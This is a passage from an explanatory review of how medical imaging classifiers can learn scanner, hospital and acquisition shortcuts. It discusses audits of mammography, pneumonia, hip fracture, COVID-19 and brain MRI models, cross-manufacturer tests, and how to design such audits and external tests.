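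Unreliable training is a likely reason. Biondetti and colleagues report that fewer networks converged as the task became harder, and that networks trained on Siemens scans converged about half as often as those trained on GE scans. They trained about 300 networks and chose the best six for each condition. The hard-task figures may therefore reflect how well training worked as much as the manufacturer. The drop for GE-trained networks in the easy task is smaller but easier to trust, because training worked well there.

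The effect also depended on the task. When Biondetti and colleagues trained networks to outline the brain, those trained on GE scans had Dice scores of 0.969 on GE scans and 0.966 on Siemens scans. The edge of the brain next to the skull is much easier to find than a faint sphere, so small differences in noise or texture have little effect on the outline.

### How strong is the link in real data?

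Experiments that plant a link between site and label prove that a model can use the site to predict the label. They can't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers choose the strength of the link. A simple way to measure that strength in an existing dataset is to predict the diagnosis from the site's name alone.

*A general prediction model for the detection of ADHD and Autism* tested how well the site's name alone predicted diagnosis, because some sites had mostly patients and others mostly healthy people. The name predicted attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) with 66.0% accuracy and autism with 55.0%, while the models based on MRI reached 67.4% and 64.3%. The researchers regarded both MRI results as much higher, but the difference for ADHD is only 1.4 percentage points. A model that identified the site from the scan and applied that site's usual diagnosis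 would have done nearly as well, although the similar accuracies don't prove that theirs worked this way. For autism, the MRI model's lead of about 9 points means that the sites' different proportions of patients can't account for all of its accuracy, though they may have contributed.

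## Audits of disease classifiers that relied on the scanner

When the scanner predicts the diagnosis in a dataset, a model trained on that dataset may learn to rely on the scanner. An audit examines the trained model for signs of this. The audits below date from 2018 to 2023 and cover image networks, each trained or adapted for a single diagnostic task. In most of them, the scanner varied with the hospital, the patients or the year, so they are stronger evidence of shortcuts in general than of reliance on the scanner.

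### Mammography: two scanners in two countries

Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023), in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, trained a network to detect breast cancer on 120,112 exams from Washington University in St. Louis and 16,693 from OPTIMAM, a British research archive. OPTIMAM contains far more cancers than ordinary screening would find. The screening exams came from two Hologic machines, the Selenia and the newer Selenia Dimensions. The first two rows below give the share of screening exams with cancer in the training data, and the third combines the underlying counts.

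| Training data | Cancer on Selenia | Cancer on Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| United Kingdom | 28.0% | 57.4% |
| Both together | 8.9% | 1.9% |

Within each country, cancer was about twice as common in exams from the newer machine. Combining the countries misleadingly reversed the link. Cancer was then almost five times as common in exams from the older machine, because most of the British exams came from it.

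Labelling may explain part of the difference in the US. An exam counted as cancer if a biopsy found cancer within 12 months, but many exams counted as cancer-free only after two years of clear follow-up. Exams from the last years of the collection could therefore qualify more easily as cancer than as cancer-free, and most of these late exams probably came from the newer machine.

The country was a much stronger cue than the scanner. The original model had an AUC of 0.945 on the combined test set, but only 0.838 on the US exams and 0.892 on the British ones. Tsue and colleagues use the term *AUC paradox* for a pooled AUC that exceeds the AUC in every subset. It arose here because the AUC compares every exam with cancer to every exam without, and in 77% of those pairs the exam with cancer was British and the other was American. A model could rank these pairs correctly just by giving British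 exams higher scores.

The researchers then changed the training data so that each country supplied half of the cancers and half of the cancer-free exams. The AUC rose to 0.861 on the US exams and 0.918 on the British ones, while the pooled AUC fell to 0.920. To measure how much country information remained in the cancer model's features, they trained a simple classifier to identify the country from them. Its AUC was 0.872 before the change and 0.692 after.

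The researchers never balanced the data by scanner, because too few American cancers came from the older machine. Balancing by country turned the newer machine from a sign of health into a sign of cancer, because with the countries weighted equally, it supplied 47% of the cancers in the screening data and 35% of the cancer-free exams. A classifier that used the cancer model's features to identify the scanner had an AUC of 0.669 before balancing and 0.723 afterwards. The first figure means little, since knowing the country alone would give about 0.65. The second is more informative because the features had lost much of their country information by then.

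For the final model, the researchers also removed *diagnostic exams*, which doctors order to investigate a suspected problem, and trained only on screening exams. The AUC for identifying the scanner from this model's features was 0.680, compared with 0.978 for a network trained directly on the images, so the cancer model retained only part of the scanner information in the images.

To check whether this information affected the cancer scores, Tsue and colleagues built two artificial test sets. One combined cancers from the newer machine with cancer-free exams from the older one, so scoring the newer machine's exams higher would raise the AUC. The other combined cancers from the older machine with cancer-free exams from the newer one. The AUC was higher in the first set by 0.083 for the US exams and 0.102 for the British ones, so the model tended to give exams from the newer machine higher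 scores.

The scanners produced no AUC paradox, however. Within the US data, the final model's AUC was 0.925 on the older machine, 0.860 on the newer one and 0.882 on both together. A formula in the paper explains how a shift in scores can leave so little trace. If scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and the AUC within each scanner is the same, then

```
pooled AUC − within-scanner AUC
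    =  p₁(1 − p₀) · [Φ((a + m)/√2) − Φ(a/√2)]
     + p₀(1 − p₁) · [Φ((a − m)/√2) − Φ(a/√2)]
```

The newer scanner raises every score by m, and a is the distance between the average scores of diseased and healthy patients on the same scanner. p₁ is the proportion of diseased patients scanned on the newer scanner, and p₀ is the proportion of healthy patients scanned on it. As before, Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve below a given value. The first line is the gain from pairs in which the diseased patient was on the newer scanner and the healthy one was on the older. The second line is the loss from the opposite pairs.

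In the US test set, p₁ was 0.86 and p₀ was 0.65. With a within-scanner AUC of 0.88, a shift of 0.3 would produce about the 0.083 difference that the researchers measured between their artificial sets. But it would raise the pooled AUC by only 0.007, a tenth of the width of that AUC's 95% confidence interval. The shift would matter more in practice, because a threshold that flags 10% of healthy women on the older machine would flag about 16% on the newer one.

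The scanner result is tentative because only 14 of the 102 cancers in the US test set came from the older machine, and the two machines' images also differ in contrast and brightness. The model may have learned to associate the newer machine with cancer, or the tissue features it uses may have higher values on that machine's images.

### Pneumonia: a strong hospital cue and a weak machine cue

Zech and colleagues' pneumonia model had an AUC of 0.931 on pooled data from Mount Sinai and the NIH, but much lower AUCs within each site. Pooling inflated its specificity even more. When the researchers set the threshold in each test set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, specificity was 70.6% on the pooled data, but 45.1% within Mount Sinai and 23.4% within the NIH.

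The pooled figure looks better because Mount Sinai supplied more than 90% of the pneumonia cases. A threshold low enough to catch most of those cases can still classify most NIH patients as negative. A pooled sensitivity of 95% allows the model to miss about 157 X-rays with pneumonia, more than half of NIH's roughly 265, so it could miss most of the pneumonia at NIH and still meet that target.

The experiment with controlled pneumonia rates also produced an inflated AUC when the hospitals' rates were reversed. With a pneumonia rate of 9.9% at the NIH and 0.1% at Mount Sinai, the AUC was 0.849 on held-out images from the two hospitals and 0.683 in Indiana. Because the inflation occurred whichever hospital had more disease, one hospital's clearer images are unlikely to explain it.

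The evidence that the model relied on individual machines is weaker. A network distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error in 6,254 test images. The emergency department's Fujifilm machines stored images with black and white reversed and added distinctive text, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand. But pneumonia rates in the two departments were fairly close, so knowing the department changes the odds of pneumonia by a factor of only 1.4, compared with about 43 for knowing the hospital. Zech and colleagues did not report the pneumonia model's AUC for each type of machine, so their audit shows that the model relied on the hospital, but only that it could have relied on the scanner.

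### Hip fracture: predicting the diagnosis without the image

In their study of hip fracture, Badgeley and colleagues had records of the scanner and many other features of the hospital visit. A model that used only the hospital variables known when the X-ray was taken, such as the scanner, the department and the priority of the order, had an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for a model that used only the image. Adding the image to the hospital variables did not improve performance.

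Classifiers could also detect much about the circumstances of the scan from the image itself. They could tell the two most common scanner models apart with an AUC of 1.00, the two most common manufacturers with 0.98, and high-priority orders from others with 0.79. The fracture model's own AUC fell to 0.52 on the fully matched test set. Together, these results strongly suggest that the model predicted fractures mainly from the circumstances of the scan.

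But the model's design made this likely. The researchers passed each X-ray through a network trained on everyday photographs, then compressed its 2,048 features into ten numbers that captured as much of the variation between images as possible. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of the ten. A small fracture adds little to the overall variation, so the compression could easily have discarded it before the fracture model was fitted. A network trained on the full images might have relied less on the scanner.

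Badgeley and colleagues did not match patients on the scanner alone, so the scanner's share of the fall in AUC is unknown. The fully matched set included only 411 of the 5,970 test X-rays and 6 of the 11 scanners.

### COVID-19: from mixed sources to sharpness and contrast

Early COVID-19 classifiers were trained on data in which all the diseased patients came from one source and all the healthy ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a classifier in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). Their 408 positive X-rays came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, and the 112,120 negative ones came from the NIH. The model lost about half of its predictive performance on a second dataset, from the Valencia region of Spain.

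The researchers tested several other explanations for the loss in performance. Simpler models lost as much. The loss also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so labelling differences didn't explain it. Training on the Spanish data and testing on the first dataset gave a similar loss, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region. However, those positives and negatives came from separate collections made at different times.

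DeGrave and colleagues edited X-rays to identify some of the cues behind the predictions. Swapping the left/right markers between a positive and a negative image changed the predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone area to the top edge of an image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19. These cues depend on how staff label images and position patients, which is part of acquisition in a broad sense but distinct from scanner noise or sharpness. The study did not separate the effects of the scanner from those of the image source.

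Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, divided 46,894 normal chest X-rays at random into two groups and changed the sharpness of one group. A network that learned to distinguish the groups could only have learned sharpness, since neither group contained disease. They trained a second network in the same way to detect changes in image contrast.

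Each detector then had to pass two tests on X-rays from Henry Ford Health, where the COVID-19 patients and the others came from the same hospitals over the same months. It had to be nearly useless at telling positives from negatives in the original images, and nearly perfect after the researchers altered the sharpness or contrast of one class. The first test would rule out any detector that mistook the haziness COVID-19 causes in parts of the lungs for low contrast.

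Applied to COVIDx, a public collection that pools several sources, the sharpness detector separated positive from negative X-rays with an AUC of 0.84 and the contrast detector with 0.81. On three collections that medical teams had curated, the AUCs ranged from 0.45 to 0.56. Zhang and colleagues also trained two COVID-19 models and compared them:

| Training data | Internal AUC | Wisconsin | Spain | MIDRC (several US institutions) |
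|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The model with the perfect internal score did far worse than the other model at outside hospitals. The detectors show that sharpness and contrast could have helped it reach that score, but COVIDx's classes may also have differed in age, positioning and markers, and the study doesn't measure how much each factor contributed to the drop in performance. The differences in sharpness also don't have to come from scanners, since cropping, resizing and compressing an image can have similar effects.

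COVIDx came from the project behind COVID-Net, one of the best-known early classifiers. According to Allen School (2021), the computer science school where DeGrave and colleagues worked, multiple hospitals had deployed COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

### Race recognition and brain MRI

Gichoya and colleagues reported in 2022 that networks can also identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray, which human experts cannot do. In a 2024 study of two widely used X-ray collections, Lotter found that acquisition and processing parameters influenced predictions of race, partly because those parameters differed between racial groups in the collections. He also found that a calibration method that used no demographic information reduced disease models' known tendency to miss illness in underserved groups. Acquisition probably does not account for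 all of a network's ability to recognize race, but the study shows that it can contribute to unequal performance as well as inflated performance.

In brain MRI, the ADHD and autism study discussed earlier did part of an audit by comparing its results with predictions from the site's name. *Machine Learning Recognizes Stages of Parkinson's Disease Using Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Chudzik, 2024) reports a result that still needs an audit. The study used 168 scans from a multi-site project, divided equally among healthy people, people with early signs of Parkinson's and people with the full disease. A simple model based on the volumes and positions of brain structures assigned 85% of the scans to the right group. Chudzik acknowledges that the groups were unevenly spread across scanners and that this may have raised the accuracy.

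Chudzik argues in defence that FreeSurfer, the software that measured the structures, gives reliable results across scanners. The earlier comparison of 1.5 T and 3 T scanners supports this only in part, because FreeSurfer's volumes for some deep grey-matter structures differed systematically between them. Chudzik's scans were all from 3 T machines, which removes one source of difference but not the others. Chudzik also divided every volume by the volume of the thalamus, so a scanner that biased the thalamus measurement would have biased all the ratios. The quality-control records included each scanner's model, and training a classifier on scanner model alone would have been an easy way to find out how much of the 85% the scanners could explain.

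### An audit, step by step

These studies used different parts of a procedure that requires only the image headers, the diagnoses and the model's scores. Suppose a hospital tests a pneumonia model on 1,000 X-rays. A portable machine took 400 of them, including 160 pneumonia cases, and a fixed machine took the other 600, including 40 pneumonia cases.

The first step is to tabulate diagnosis by scanner. Here, 40% of the portable X-rays show pneumonia but only 7% of the fixed ones do. The table should cover the training data as well as the test data, since the model learns only from the training data. It should also break the counts down by country or hospital, given what happened with the two mammography machines, and by protocol, software version and year where the header records them. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) describes a free tool that summarizes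 large X-ray collections and selects images for people to check. A table can show that a shortcut was available but not that the model used it, and it can't include a variable that nobody recorded.

The next check is a *metadata-only baseline*, a model trained to predict the diagnosis without any image. In the example, ranking patients by machine alone gives an AUC of 0.75. With more fields, the baseline can pick up combinations that a simple table would not show, as in the hip study. It should use only information available before anyone reads the image, because a field such as the time until the radiologist's report may already reflect the diagnosis. A variant is to keep only the part of the image that contains no anatomy. When Tsue and colleagues erased the breast from mammograms and left only the text markers that technologists add, a network still predicted cancer in the US data with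 an AUC of 0.691. A high baseline AUC makes the image model's AUC unconvincing until further tests support it, but it doesn't show that the image model works the same way as the baseline.

The third step compares the pooled AUC with the AUC within each scanner. The table below makes this comparison for two hypothetical models that detect pneumonia equally well on any one scanner. The first model also adds one standard deviation to the score of every portable X-ray.

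| Measure | Model that favours portable X-rays | Model unaffected by the machine |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of the machine alone | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Pooled AUC | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| AUC within each machine | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| AUC on a set matched for machine | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Healthy patients flagged, fixed machine | 10% | 10% |
| Healthy patients flagged, portable machine | 39% | 10% |

The within-scanner AUC better estimates how well a model ranks patients scanned on the same machine. But a small difference between it and the pooled AUC is weak evidence that a model is free of scanner effects, as the mammography formula showed. The within-scanner AUC can also be very imprecise for a scanner with few diseased patients. A within-source AUC couldn't be calculated for the COVID-19 datasets where each source supplied only one class, because an AUC requires patients from both classes.

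In the fourth step, the auditor selects healthy patients in the same proportions across scanners as the diseased patients, then runs the model again on this matched set. If the shortcut produced much of the AUC, the AUC will fall. It may fall slightly below the within-scanner figures, as in the example, because the matched set still contains pairs of patients from different scanners, and the scanner shift now hurts the ranking about as often as it helps.

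Matching on more variables tests more possible shortcuts but makes it harder to tell which one mattered. A good sequence is to match on the scanner alone, then on patient traits alone, then on both. Matching also discards data and can leave unrecorded variables unbalanced. If the matched patients without the target disease have other illnesses that resemble it, they are also harder to classify, so the AUC could drop even for a model that ignores the scanner.

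The last step compares the scores of healthy patients on different scanners. None of them has the disease, so different disease rates can't explain a difference in scores. This step can also use more exams, since the US mammography test set had only 14 cancers from the older machine but 3,994 cancer-free exams. Tsue and colleagues compared the score distributions with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two groups in the share of patients below any given score. It detects shifts that the AUC misses, but this step can't detect a scanner effect that occurs only in diseased tissue, such as a thick slice that makes nodules fainter. Like a travelling-subject study, it also can't separate a learned link between scanner and disease from a physical change in the image.

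### Why heat maps rarely show the scanner

Developers often check a model with a heat map, which colours the image regions that contributed most to the prediction. Heat maps work reasonably well when the cue is in one place. DeGrave and colleagues' heat maps highlighted left/right markers, arrows and image borders, and the swapping experiment confirmed that the markers affected the model's predictions.

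A scanner signature is spread across the whole image. Suppose that each of the 49 regions of an X-ray adds 0.1 to the log odds of disease because of its noise texture, and that a metal marker in one corner adds another 0.5. The marker will be the brightest spot on a map of these contributions, although it accounts for only 9% of the total. When Zech and colleagues mapped the cues that identified a hospital, so many regions helped identify it that they had to subtract the average to make the strongest ones stand out. Subtracting the average makes markers easier to see by removing the part of the signal that is spread evenly over the image.

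Heat maps can also give false reassurance, because they show where in the image a network found its evidence but not which property of the pixels mattered. Sharpness is easiest to measure at edges, and a chest X-ray has many in the ribs and the blood vessels of the lungs. A network that used sharpness to recognize the scanner could therefore produce a map centred on the lungs, just as a network that detected pneumonia would.

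Auditors can learn more by changing the image. DeGrave and colleagues trained a generative network to make COVID-negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and the reverse. The network changed the haziness of the lungs, which is a real sign of COVID-19, but it also changed the markers and the brightness of the borders. When a scanner's signature is spread over the whole image, an auditor can alter the sharpness, noise or contrast of every image by a realistic amount and measure how much the classifier's scores move. This tests one property at a time and will miss any that the auditor doesn't think to change.

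### When the scanner stands in for severity or referral

A model can give higher scores to one scanner's patients because those patients are sicker. Mount Sinai's portable X-rays, for instance, came from its less stable patients. Audits usually call patients "healthy" if they lack the target disease, so even the healthy patients in this group may have had fluid in their lungs or a partly collapsed lung, both of which can look like pneumonia. A model that responded only to the lungs could then flag 39% of healthy patients with portable X-rays and 10% of other healthy patients, as in the example.

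The hip study leaves the same doubt. The network could predict from the image whether a doctor had marked the order as urgent. It may have inferred this from the machine, the patient's bones, or an awkward position caused by pain. Matching on urgency removes all of these cues, including any that are real signs of injury.

If some patients had X-rays on both machines within a few hours, the auditor can compare each patient's two scores, which removes most of the difference in severity. Otherwise, the auditor can compare people without the disease who needed similar amounts of oxygen or had the same other diagnoses. If the score difference disappears, severity is the more likely explanation. If it remains, the scanner becomes a more plausible cause, although unmeasured differences between the patients could still contribute.

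Sometimes the disease itself affects image acquisition. Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, note that tremor in Parkinson's disease can blur an MRI scan, and that people with dementia may find it harder to follow instructions to lie still. Because the illness causes the blur, a classifier that uses it may do well at several hospitals. It would do worse after a hospital adopted a faster sequence, which leaves less time for movement, and in patients whose medication had controlled their tremor before the scan.

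## Testing models on scanners they were not trained on

An audit covers only the scanners in the data. To find out how a model performs on other machines, researchers train it on images from some scanners and test it on images from the rest. Some models perform almost as well on the new scanners, but at least one did no better than guessing.

### Losses between manufacturers

Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, split each of seven public datasets into two groups by scanner manufacturer. For each group, they trained a convolutional network on two-thirds of the patients and tested it on held-out patients from both groups. They repeated this ten times with different random seeds. The table shows how the average AUC changed when the test scans came from the other manufacturer. The last column averages this change over the two training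 groups.

| Dataset and task | Groups | Trained on first group | Trained on second group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate MRI, tumour in slice | Siemens / other | −0.286 | −0.035 | −0.161 |
| Breast MRI, cancer stage above 2 | GE / Siemens | −0.072 | +0.005 | −0.034 |
| Chest X-ray, enlarged heart | "3" / "5" (anonymized) | −0.018 | −0.116 | −0.067 |
| Lung CT, malignant nodule | GE / other | −0.032 | −0.048 | −0.040 |
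| Head and neck CT, tumour in slice | GE / other | −0.018 | −0.015 | −0.017 |
| Throat CT, papillomavirus status | GE / Toshiba | +0.002 | +0.013 | +0.008 |
| Kidney CT, tumour in slice | Siemens / other | not listed | −0.056 | – |

Guo and colleagues report average AUC changes of −0.097 for MRI, −0.067 for X-ray and about −0.02 for CT. This order fits the physics, since CT has a calibrated brightness scale and most MRI does not. But the MRI average depends heavily on one prostate model, which was trained on Siemens scans and whose AUC fell from 0.791 to 0.505. The other three MRI changes average only −0.034, close to the CT figure, and the X-ray average comes from a single dataset.

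The paper also has two inconsistencies. Its text refers to fourteen combinations of dataset and training manufacturer, but its table lists thirteen, omitting the kidney model trained on Siemens scans. An appendix also describes the Siemens-trained prostate models as the ones that transferred well, but the table shows the opposite. Swapped labels could explain this contradiction without changing the average, but it remains uncertain which direction of transfer produced the largest fall.

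Results varied widely between runs. The breast models trained on GE scans had an average AUC of 0.836 on GE scans (standard deviation 0.085) and 0.764 on Siemens scans (standard deviation 0.138). If the ten runs were independent, this fall of 0.072 would be about 1.4 times its standard error, but the runs drew on the same patients, so the real uncertainty is larger. The fall for the prostate models is about 11 times its standard error and can't be due to chance in training.

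A difference in performance between scanners could still be due to something other than the scanner. The prostate scans came from three Dutch centres and the lung scans from seven academic institutions. If the centres tended to use different manufacturers, then switching manufacturers also meant switching hospitals and patients.

In *Effects of MRI scanner manufacturers in classification tasks with deep learning models*, Kushol, Parnianpour and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on brain MRI. They trained each network to distinguish patients from healthy people using scans from one manufacturer (GE, Philips or Siemens), then tested it on scans from the other two combined. The table gives the accuracy of ADDFormer, usually their best network, on scans from the training manufacturer and then on scans from the others.

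| Task and dataset | Trained on GE | Trained on Philips | Trained on Siemens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease, ADNI1 | 86% → 86% | 85% → 71% | 88% → 79% |
| Alzheimer's disease, ADNI2 | 89% → 80% | 91% → 75% | 86% → 83% |
| Mild cognitive impairment, ADNI1 | 75% → 71% | 71% → 64% | 71% → 66% |
| Parkinson's disease, PPMI | 88% → 63% | 82% → 67% | 72% → 60% |
| Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), CALSNIC2 | 82% → 61% | 79% → 62% | 78% → 68% |

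The Alzheimer's results are the most informative, because patients and healthy people had similar average ages whichever manufacturer's machine scanned them. Accuracy in these tests fell by 0 to 16 percentage points. The high starting accuracy seems to come partly from uniform data. When Kushol and colleagues used ADNI1 scans from all three manufacturers, but about as many in total as they had used from one, ADDFormer scored only 79%.

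Age differences may also explain the larger falls for Parkinson's disease. PPMI had few healthy people on GE and Philips machines, so the researchers added healthy people from ADNI2. Matching the number of patients would have taken about 89 extra people for GE, 74 for Philips and 17 for Siemens. ADNI2's healthy participants were about 75 years old on average, while PPMI's patients were about 62. A network could therefore have reached much of its 88% on GE scans by recognizing older brains, then lost this advantage on Siemens scans, where most of the healthy people came from PPMI. Such a network should still do well on Philips scans, but Kushol and colleagues combined the Philips and Siemens results, so their table can't show whether it did.

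The drops in accuracy for ALS are also hard to interpret because CALSNIC2 had only 49 scans from GE machines. The training set was tiny, and the 82% accuracy comes from repeated tests on about seven scans at a time (15% of the 49).

### Losses at hospitals left out of training

Many developers have data from several hospitals and want to know how their model would do at another one. In *leave-one-centre-out* testing, they train the model on data from all but one hospital, test it on the one left out, and repeat until each hospital has been left out once.

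Alanazi and Alsharif (2026), in *Domain Shift in Breast DCE-MRI Tumor Segmentation*, applied this method to a network that outlines breast tumours on contrast-enhanced MRI. Their data came from three groups of centres called Duke, ISPY2 and NACT. For comparison, they also trained and tested a network on a random split that mixed all three. These are the average Dice scores for the version that used one image per patient:

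| Centre group | Mixed split | Group left out of training | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke | 0.446 | 0.402 | 0.044 |
| ISPY2 | 0.687 | 0.469 | 0.218 |
| NACT | 0.595 | 0.481 | 0.114 |
| All test cases | 0.662 | 0.451 | 0.211 |

The overall fall of 0.211 overstates the average loss per group. The mixed test set gave the most weight to ISPY2, the largest and highest-scoring group, and included only 6 cases from NACT. The leave-one-out tests gave each group equal weight. Weighting the mixed results equally too gives an average of 0.576 and reduces the fall to 0.125.

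Some of that fall may reflect less training data. Alanazi and Alsharif trained all three leave-one-out networks on the same number of cases, which makes the groups easier to compare. The network tested on ISPY2 could train only on Duke and NACT. Because ISPY2 is the largest of the three groups, the other two contain at most 969 of the 1,454 cases. All three networks therefore had fewer training cases than the mixed-split network, which had 1,054.

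A second version of the network used three images per patient, one taken before the contrast injection and two after it. On the mixed split, this raised the Dice score from 0.662 to 0.695. On groups left out of training, the score was 0.442, slightly below the simpler version's 0.451. A developer who had tested only on the mixed split would have chosen the three-image version and gained nothing at a new hospital.

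Other studies also report drops of varying size. *White Matter Infarct Detection with Transformer and Auto-ML-Derived Models* (2026) reports that a network that outlines strokes had a Dice score of 0.611 on data from several institutions but 0.24 to 0.41 on an independent set. In *Large-Scale Multi-Center CT and MRI Segmentation of Pancreas with Deep Learning* (2024), the Dice score of a network that outlines the pancreas fell from 0.850 to 0.811 on 40 outside MRI scans.

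### Mammography encoders on 15 datasets

Large pretrained encoders might reduce these losses because they were trained on images from many sources. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift*, Nguyen, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested 15 frozen encoders on 15 datasets from 12 countries or regions. They used the encoders' features to train simple classifiers for breast density, cancer, and the BI-RADS category, a radiologist's grade of how suspicious a mammogram looks. They trained each classifier on one dataset and tested it on others that had suitable labels.

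On the outside datasets, AUC fell by an average of 0.092 for both density and BI-RADS but rose by 0.017 for cancer. The datasets define the cancer task differently, so the rise doesn't mean that cancer is easier to find on a new scanner. VinDr-Mammo, a Vietnamese dataset, labels BI-RADS 1 and 2 as cancer-free and 5 as cancer, which leaves out the doubtful cases in the middle that are hardest to classify. Other datasets contain far more cancers than ordinary screening would find.

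The encoders MaMA and Mammo-FM had the highest AUCs for cancer on outside data, at 0.718 and 0.714. Both learned from mammograms paired with text. But DINOv3, an encoder trained on everyday photographs, reached 0.677 and outperformed several encoders made for mammography. When Nguyen and colleagues trained DINOv3 further on mammograms from a single American collection, its AUC fell to 0.626. Training on more medical images therefore doesn't guarantee better results on outside data, especially if the images all come from one source.

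Encoders' rankings by internal and outside AUC agreed more closely for BI-RADS (rank correlation 0.89) than for cancer (0.61). In two-dimensional maps of the best encoders' features, images still grouped by dataset, so an encoder can do comparatively well on outside data without discarding all traces of the source.

### Models that kept their accuracy

Vach, Wolf and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility and across-site transferability of an improved deep learning approach*, trained a network to find aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) using 235 scans from Siemens machines at one German hospital. They then tested it on two sets of 70 scans from other institutions, one from Siemens machines and the other from GE, Philips, Hitachi and Canon machines.

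| Measure | Siemens, other institutions | Other manufacturers, other institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Aneurysms found | 97% | 92% |
| False alarms per scan | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| False alarms per scan, images not preprocessed | 47.6 | 3,221 |

Both test sets came from outside the hospital, so this comparison separates the effect of the manufacturer from that of changing hospitals better than most. The preprocessing corrected shading, converted each scan to 1-millimetre voxels, cropped it and rescaled its brightness. Without these steps, the network still found 94% and 89% of the aneurysms. Sensitivity alone would not have revealed the roughly 70-fold difference in false alarms.

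The result is encouraging but not conclusive. The test sets contained 38 and 47 aneurysms, so the percentages correspond to about 37 and 43 found. With so few aneurysms, the true change in sensitivity could be anything from a gain of 6 percentage points to a loss of 17. Vach and colleagues also compared seven ways of preparing the images and highlighted the one that did best on the outside scans, which makes the figures somewhat optimistic. The training scans came from one manufacturer, but they included several scanner models and were split almost evenly between 1.5 T and 3 T.

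*Improving the generalizability of convolutional neural network-based segmentation on CMR images* (2019) describes a network that was trained only on 1.5 T Siemens heart MRI scans but outlined the heart about equally well on Siemens and Philips machines, and at 1.5 T and 3 T. However, for one of the two test datasets, the researchers left out six people with Dice scores below 0.50, because only 33 people in that dataset had 3 T scans and a few very low scores could have dominated the average. Occasional complete failures on a new scanner would produce scores this low, so the comparison can't rule out more frequent failures at one field strength.

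### Does field strength matter more than the scanner?

Field strength changes the contrast between tissues, so changing it might reduce accuracy more than changing to another machine at the same strength. *The reliability of a deep learning model in clinical out-of-distribution MRI data* cites an earlier study that found this pattern in a simpler kind of classifier. The classifier's accuracy fell most when it was trained on 1.5 T scans and tested on 3 T scans, or the reverse, and it did well on new scanners of the same strength.

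The heart MRI results don't show this pattern, and the aneurysm results are too imprecise to confirm it or rule it out. On external Siemens scans, Vach and colleagues' network had an average Dice score of 0.66 at 1.5 T and 0.55 at 3 T, a difference that was not statistically significant. The network had been trained on both field strengths, so these scores don't show how well it would work at a field strength missing from its training data.

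*Machine learning in neuroimaging for predicting H3K27M mutations in diffuse midline gliomas* (2026), a systematic review of studies that predict a gene mutation in a type of brain tumour, found that field strength was associated with differences in the studies' results. But those results came from internal tests, and the studies also differed in their patients and methods, so the review can't show how a model trained at one field strength performs at another.

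### Designing the test

Images from the test scanner have to be kept out of every step of development. Developers sometimes exclude them from training but then use them to choose the preprocessing, the threshold or the final version of the network. If a patient was scanned on both a training and a test machine, all of that patient's scans should be on the same side of the split. For a classifier built on a pretrained encoder, the encoder's training data also count as development data. Nguyen and colleagues used EMBED, an American collection, as one of their external tests for BI-RADS, but the encoders MaMA and Mammo-FM had already been trained on it. They acknowledge that such overlap may have had a small effect.

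Training and testing in both directions helps to separate the loss from differences in difficulty. Let A(1→2) be the AUC of a model trained on scanner 1 and tested on scanner 2. The average loss is

```
loss = ½ · [ A(1→1) − A(1→2)  +  A(2→2) − A(2→1) ]
```

If scanner 2's patients are harder to diagnose, the first difference makes the loss look too large and the second makes it look too small by the same amount, so the errors cancel. If one training set is better than the other, that effect also cancels, provided it changes the AUC by the same amount on both test sets.

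In Guo and colleagues' table, the prostate AUC fell by 0.286 in one direction and 0.035 in the other. The gaps are closer in size when the two models are compared on the same test scans. On scans from the other manufacturers, the Siemens-trained model had an AUC of 0.505, which was 0.187 lower than the 0.692 of the model trained on those manufacturers' scans. On Siemens scans, the Siemens-trained model did better by 0.134. Both methods give the same average drop, 0.161. Reporting only one direction can mislead, as it would have for the networks that searched for artificial spheres in head CT scans.

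Patients should be comparable across scanners in age, severity and reason for the scan, and the same test should establish their diagnoses. If full matching is impossible, developers can change the hospital and the scanner separately:

| | Scanner model used in training | New scanner model |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital, new patients | Ordinary internal test | Mainly the effect of the scanner, if both machines get similar patients |
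| New hospital | Mainly the effect of patients, staff and local settings | Both effects together |

Most external tests fill only the bottom right cell. The aneurysm study compared manufacturers at new hospitals, but it did not fill the bottom left cell, because 45 of the 70 Siemens scans from those hospitals came from scanner models that were not in the training data.

Developers should fix the threshold before the test, using only data from the training scanners. *PANDA* (2026) describes a model that estimates a fetus's age from patches of a brain MRI scan and treats a large error as a sign of abnormality. Each normal fetus's largest error averaged 1.37 weeks in the internal test and 2.09 weeks in the external test. The external figure was slightly higher than the 2.04 weeks for internal fetuses with enlarged fluid spaces in the brain. External fetuses with brain bleeding averaged 3.40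 weeks, so the model still separated the external groups to some extent. But a threshold chosen on the internal data would probably have flagged many normal fetuses in the external test. Choosing a new threshold on the external data would have hidden this problem.

The test should also report calibration, for example by fitting

```
log odds of disease = a + b · (log odds predicted by the model)
```

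to the results from each scanner. Perfect calibration gives a = 0 and b = 1. If a is below 0 while b stays at 1, the model overestimates everyone's risk on that scanner. If b is below 1, its predictions are too extreme.

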